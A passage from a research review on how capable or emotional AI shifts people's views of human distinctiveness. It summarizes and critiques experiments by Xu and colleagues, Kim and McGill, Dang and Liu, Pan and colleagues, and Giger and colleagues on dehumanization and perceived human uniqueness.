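Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) did find the drop that Santoro and Monin had expected. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, they ran three experiments with 920 people in China. Some participants read that robots had reached a remarkable level of agency, with ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot as examples. Others read that robots still had very little, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the robot Spot as examples. Participants then rated seven capacities, such as planning and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

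In the first experiment, with 240 people, the average was 4.65 after the text about capable robots, 5.20 after the text about limited ones, and 5.01 with no text. In the second experiment, with 350 people, the average was again lower after the text about capable robots than after the text about limited ones, by 0.42 points. Ratings for capacities to feel, such as experiencing emotions, did not change.

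Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to distinctiveness threat, the sense that the line between humans and machines is blurring. In the second experiment, people who had read about capable robots reported more of this threat (5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.09), but it accounted for only about a fifth of the drop (0.08 of the 0.42 points).

The third experiment varied the threat by having its 330 participants read either that robots' behavior shows humanlike agency or that it comes from fundamentally different mechanisms. Those who read the first claim rated agency as less essential to humans, by about 0.2 standard deviations (p = 0.034). However, the two texts also differed in how much agency they attributed to robots, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of feeling threatened.

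The rating scale is a bigger problem because each answer covers both humans and robots. Someone who learns that ChatGPT plans well may reasonably answer that planning is essential to robots too, which lowers the score even if their idea of a human has not changed. In the first experiment, even the lowest average stayed on the human side of the midpoint. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans, and logic and language did not lose importance on their scale.

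Xu and colleagues explain the disagreement differently. They note that the earlier list included abilities machines have long had, such as computing and detecting sounds, which people probably never thought very important to being human. Either explanation could be right, and repeating the experiment with a question only about humans would help decide between them.

### Seeing people as more like machines

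Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, tested assimilation in five preregistered experiments. They varied how well an agent seemed to understand, express or respond to emotion, and then measured how participants saw or treated people. All the differences in the table are statistically significant.

| Study (participants) | More emotional agent | Less emotional agent | Measure | More emotional | Less emotional |
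|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (195) | Dancing robot | Same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions (1–7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| 2 (451), ordinary abilities | Dancing robot | Same robot doing parkour | Dehumanization of people (1–7) | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| 2, superhuman vision | Dancing robot | Same robot doing parkour | Dehumanization of people (1–7) | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| 3 (651) | Therapy program | Survey-analysis program | Dehumanization of people (1–7) | 3.12 | 2.86 |
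| 4 (280) | Empathetic AI | AI without real empathy | Humanness of a stranger (0–100) | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| 4 | Empathetic AI | AI without real empathy | Chose an Amazon gift card | 65% | 52% |
| 5 (331) | Assistant that adapts its tone | Assistant that writes summaries | Humanness of a human operator (0–100) | 83.7 | 88.3 |
| 5 | Assistant that adapts its tone | Assistant that writes summaries | Donated a bonus to help staff | 37% | 50% |

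In the first study, participants watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas and read that it was built for search and rescue. Those who saw it dance attributed more mind to it, and were then more willing to support replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing workers in tiny capsule rooms. General attitudes toward people were the same in both groups, so dislike of humanity doesn't explain the result.

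The second and third studies measured dehumanization by asking participants to rate people in general on eight statements covering both dimensions. Bastian, Denson and Haslam had used the same statements for criminal offenders.

The last two studies involved real money. In the fourth, participants read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose whether they would receive a $25 gift card from Amazon or Costco if they won a draw. In the fifth, they could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff. In both, participants placed the AI and a person on the same slider, from an object with no intelligence (0) to a mature human (100). When the AI was more emotional, they placed it 10 to 14 points higher and the person about 5 points lower.

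Kim and McGill base their explanation on a model of how an example affects people's view of a category. After thinking about a politician involved in a scandal, people trust politicians in general less, because they treat the example as typical. When an example is too extreme to be typical, people use it as a point of comparison instead, and their view of the category moves away from it. The second study tested this with a superhuman version of the robot that could see infrared and X-rays, and that robot's dancing made people seem more human. The reversal also counts against the idea that participants thought less of people for being outperformed, since the superhuman robot should then have had the worst effect.

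In a supplementary study, an AI agent with a humanlike appearance reduced donations to a humanitarian charity, but humanlike features on a product without AI did not. Kim and McGill take this to mean that a humanlike appearance has this effect only when people also see a mind in the object.

Every comparison in these experiments is between two machines. Without a group that read about something else, such as trees, the experiments can't show whether the emotional agent made people seem less human or the unemotional one made them seem more human. The article about limited AI in the fourth study praised people by saying that AI lacks "the intrinsic human empathy and intuition" needed for deep connection. In the fifth study, only the description of the less emotional assistant mentioned customers being connected to a human operator, and that reminder alone might have increased donations to operators.

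The effects on how people were seen or treated were also modest, between about 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations on the rating scales. The gift card result may also have arisen because an enthusiastic article about AI made a technology company more attractive. Still, the effects went in the same direction with robots, therapy programs and customer service, and no single flaw in the materials explains all five results. AI's influence on human relations need not be harmful. The review *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites research in which AI encouraged people to help one another.

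### Judging people who consult AI

In eight preregistered studies with 2,317 participants, Dang and Liu (2024, *Extended artificial intelligence aversion*) found that people saw someone who consulted AI as less human than someone who consulted a human expert. The online supplement, *Extended AI Aversion*, gives scores on both of Haslam's dimensions, on a 1-to-7 scale, for three of the studies.

| What the person wanted (participants) | Human Nature, asked AI | Human Nature, asked a person | Human Uniqueness, asked AI | Human Uniqueness, asked a person |
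|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a wedding gift (250) | 5.26 | 6.05 | 5.52 | 6.01 |
| Reading for an essay (300) | 5.22 | 5.76 | 5.42 | 5.73 |
| A medical diagnosis (297) | 5.41 | 5.70 | 5.71 | 5.74 |

Human Nature fell each time, and by more than Human Uniqueness did. In the medical case, Human Uniqueness did not change significantly. So the user of a machine seems to lose mainly the qualities that people think machines lack.

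These scores partly measure liking, though. Undesirable traits, such as "jealous" and "rude", lowered a person's scores, so anyone who seems pleasant will score high on both dimensions. Liking is a less convincing explanation for the medical case, where only one score fell.

Dang and Liu found that the effect weakened when participants read that the AI understood emotions at a human level. Kim and McGill found that emotional agents made people seem less human. Both findings could be true, though they appear to conflict. Suppose an impression of a person is a weighted average of the usual view of people and the view of a machine. In this invented example, people normally score 90 out of 100, a cold machine 30 and a warm machine 40.

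If the cold machine seems so unlike a person that it gets a weight of only 5%, the person scores 87. If the warm machine seems humanlike enough to get 20%, the person scores 80. The person therefore scores lower with the warm machine than with the cold one, as in Kim and McGill's experiments. But if a story ties the person to the machine, both machines might get a weight of 20%. The person then scores 78 with the cold machine and 80 with the warm one, so the warm machine leads to the higher score, as in Dang and Liu's experiments.

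Dang and Liu's own explanation is that people, especially those who dislike AI, see an AI user as less similar to themselves. Neither team tested the weighted average.

### How firmly people hold the boundary

In *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, Pan, Xu and Ward (2025) surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19. Participants rated humans and AI from 0 to 10 on acting with purpose (agency) and on feeling (experience). Humans averaged 8.41 for agency and 8.69 for experience, and AI averaged 4.63 and 2.71. Pan and colleagues call the gap between the human and AI ratings "perceived human uniqueness", which is different from Haslam's Human Uniqueness.

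Adolescents who used AI more showed a smaller gap between their ratings of humans and AI. For each extra point on a five-point scale of use, the gap was 0.61 smaller for agency and 0.79 smaller for experience. Nearly all of this came from higher ratings of AI, and ratings of humans did not differ significantly. That doesn't support assimilation, which predicts lower ratings of humans as well. The survey can't show whether using AI changed anyone's views, and its questions about use covered things like unlocking a phone by face, which involve no humanlike agent.

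Adolescents who generally anthropomorphize more, and who might say that the wind has intentions, rated AI higher and humans lower. This looks like assimilation, but careless answers would produce it too. Someone who clicks near the middle of every scale will rate the wind and AI unusually high and humans unusually low.

Older adolescents also rated humans lower, by 0.30 points per year of age for agency and 0.21 for experience, although they used AI no more than younger ones and rated it the same. Pan and colleagues suggest that stress or a growing awareness of human limitations may explain this. Researchers who ignored age could mistake the pattern for an effect of technology.

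Some people believe that machines can never cross the boundary. Giger, Piçarra and colleagues (2024), in *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale*, measured this belief in seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants. The final scale has five statements, each beginning "Even if ultrasophisticated, a robot will". Four are about robots never feeling the same emotions as humans, using language in the same way, having consciousness or having morality, and the other is that a robot will always be a mechanical imitation. Although the scale's name resembles both of Haslam's terms, it measures a single belief that covers parts of each dimension.

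In one study, 100 people filled in the scale and then watched a video of a mechanical or a lifelike robot. Those with a stronger belief saw less warmth in the robot (a correlation of −0.34) but not significantly less competence (−0.19). Giger and colleagues had predicted this, since they regard warmth, not competence, as central to being human. However, the difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08). In another study, people with a stronger belief had more negative feelings, such as fear and disgust, toward the lifelike robot, but not significantly more toward the mechanical one.

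The belief might also determine who is prone to assimilation. According to Kim and McGill, a machine lowers people's view of humans only when they see the machine as similar enough to a human. Someone who is certain that no robot could ever feel should therefore be unaffected by an empathetic chatbot. Researchers could test this by giving participants Giger's scale before an experiment like Kim and McGill's.

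### Gains in feeling and gains in thinking

Kim and McGill's third study comes closest to comparing the effects of a machine that feels with one that only thinks. Participants read about one of three invented medical services. EmpathicMind offers therapy and responds to subtle emotions, InsightMind diagnoses illness from scans and records, and Mind Pre-check summarizes survey answers. Participants rated the program's mind and then people in general. All scores run from 1 to 7, and the figure marked "derived" comes from the published overall score.

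| Program | Program's agency | Program's experience | Denial of Human Nature to people | Denial of Human Uniqueness to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmpathicMind | 4.05 | 2.13 | 3.13 | 3.10 |
| InsightMind | 3.81 | 1.55 | 2.84 | 3.00 (derived) |
| Mind Pre-check | 3.36 | 1.44 | 2.77 | 2.94 |

The diagnostic program seemed better than the survey program at thinking but not at feeling, and it did not make people seem less human. The therapy program did make people seem less human, mainly by making them seem mechanical and cold. Kim and McGill conclude that a machine's apparent capacity to feel causes assimilation, in which people are seen as more like machines, and that people are then seen as less human only on the matching dimension, Human Nature.

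The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Denial of Human Uniqueness also rose with the therapy program, though not quite significantly (p = 0.067), by about 0.17 standard deviations compared with 0.26 for Human Nature. Those figures are too close to show that only one dimension changed, and in the second study both did. The therapy program also seemed at least as good at thinking as the diagnostic one, so the study can't isolate the effect of feeling.

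Together with the experiments by Xu and colleagues, this suggests that people see thinking as less essential to being human when machines think better, and see other people as less human when machines seem to feel. But this pattern comes from comparing studies that were done in different countries and asked different questions. Xu and colleagues did not describe robots as better at feeling, and Kim and McGill did not ask which traits are essential to being human.

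A single experiment could fill both gaps. Some participants would read about an AI that has improved at feeling, thinking, both or neither, and others would read about trees. All of them would then answer a question about which traits are essential to being human, which would not mention machines, and rate an ordinary stranger on Human Nature and Human Uniqueness.

It's also unclear what people would stress instead if machines came to seem emotional. Most of Santoro and Monin's distinctive attributes involve feelings, beliefs or relationships, so few would remain if machines seemed to have those. People might turn to the body, as in a saying Xu and colleagues quote, that machines have only a chip while humans have a heart.

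Kim and McGill excluded androids, robots that closely resemble people. They suspect that an android might threaten people's sense of being human so strongly that people would defend other humans' humanity instead of discounting it. They also leave open whether assimilation extends to how people see themselves. An employee who works beside a warm, tireless assistant might become more willing to accept poor conditions or value their own human qualities more.

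These experiments also leave long-term effects untested, because they measured people's views soon after a short text or video. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a month of repeated exposure to a relationship-seeking AI raised users' belief that AI is conscious by about 5 percentage points, whereas one exposure had no clear effect. If assimilation depends on seeing a mind in AI, months of conversation with a warm chatbot could affect people's view of one another more than a single article does. The effect could also fade as the novelty wears off, and Santoro and Monin raise the same possibility for contrast.
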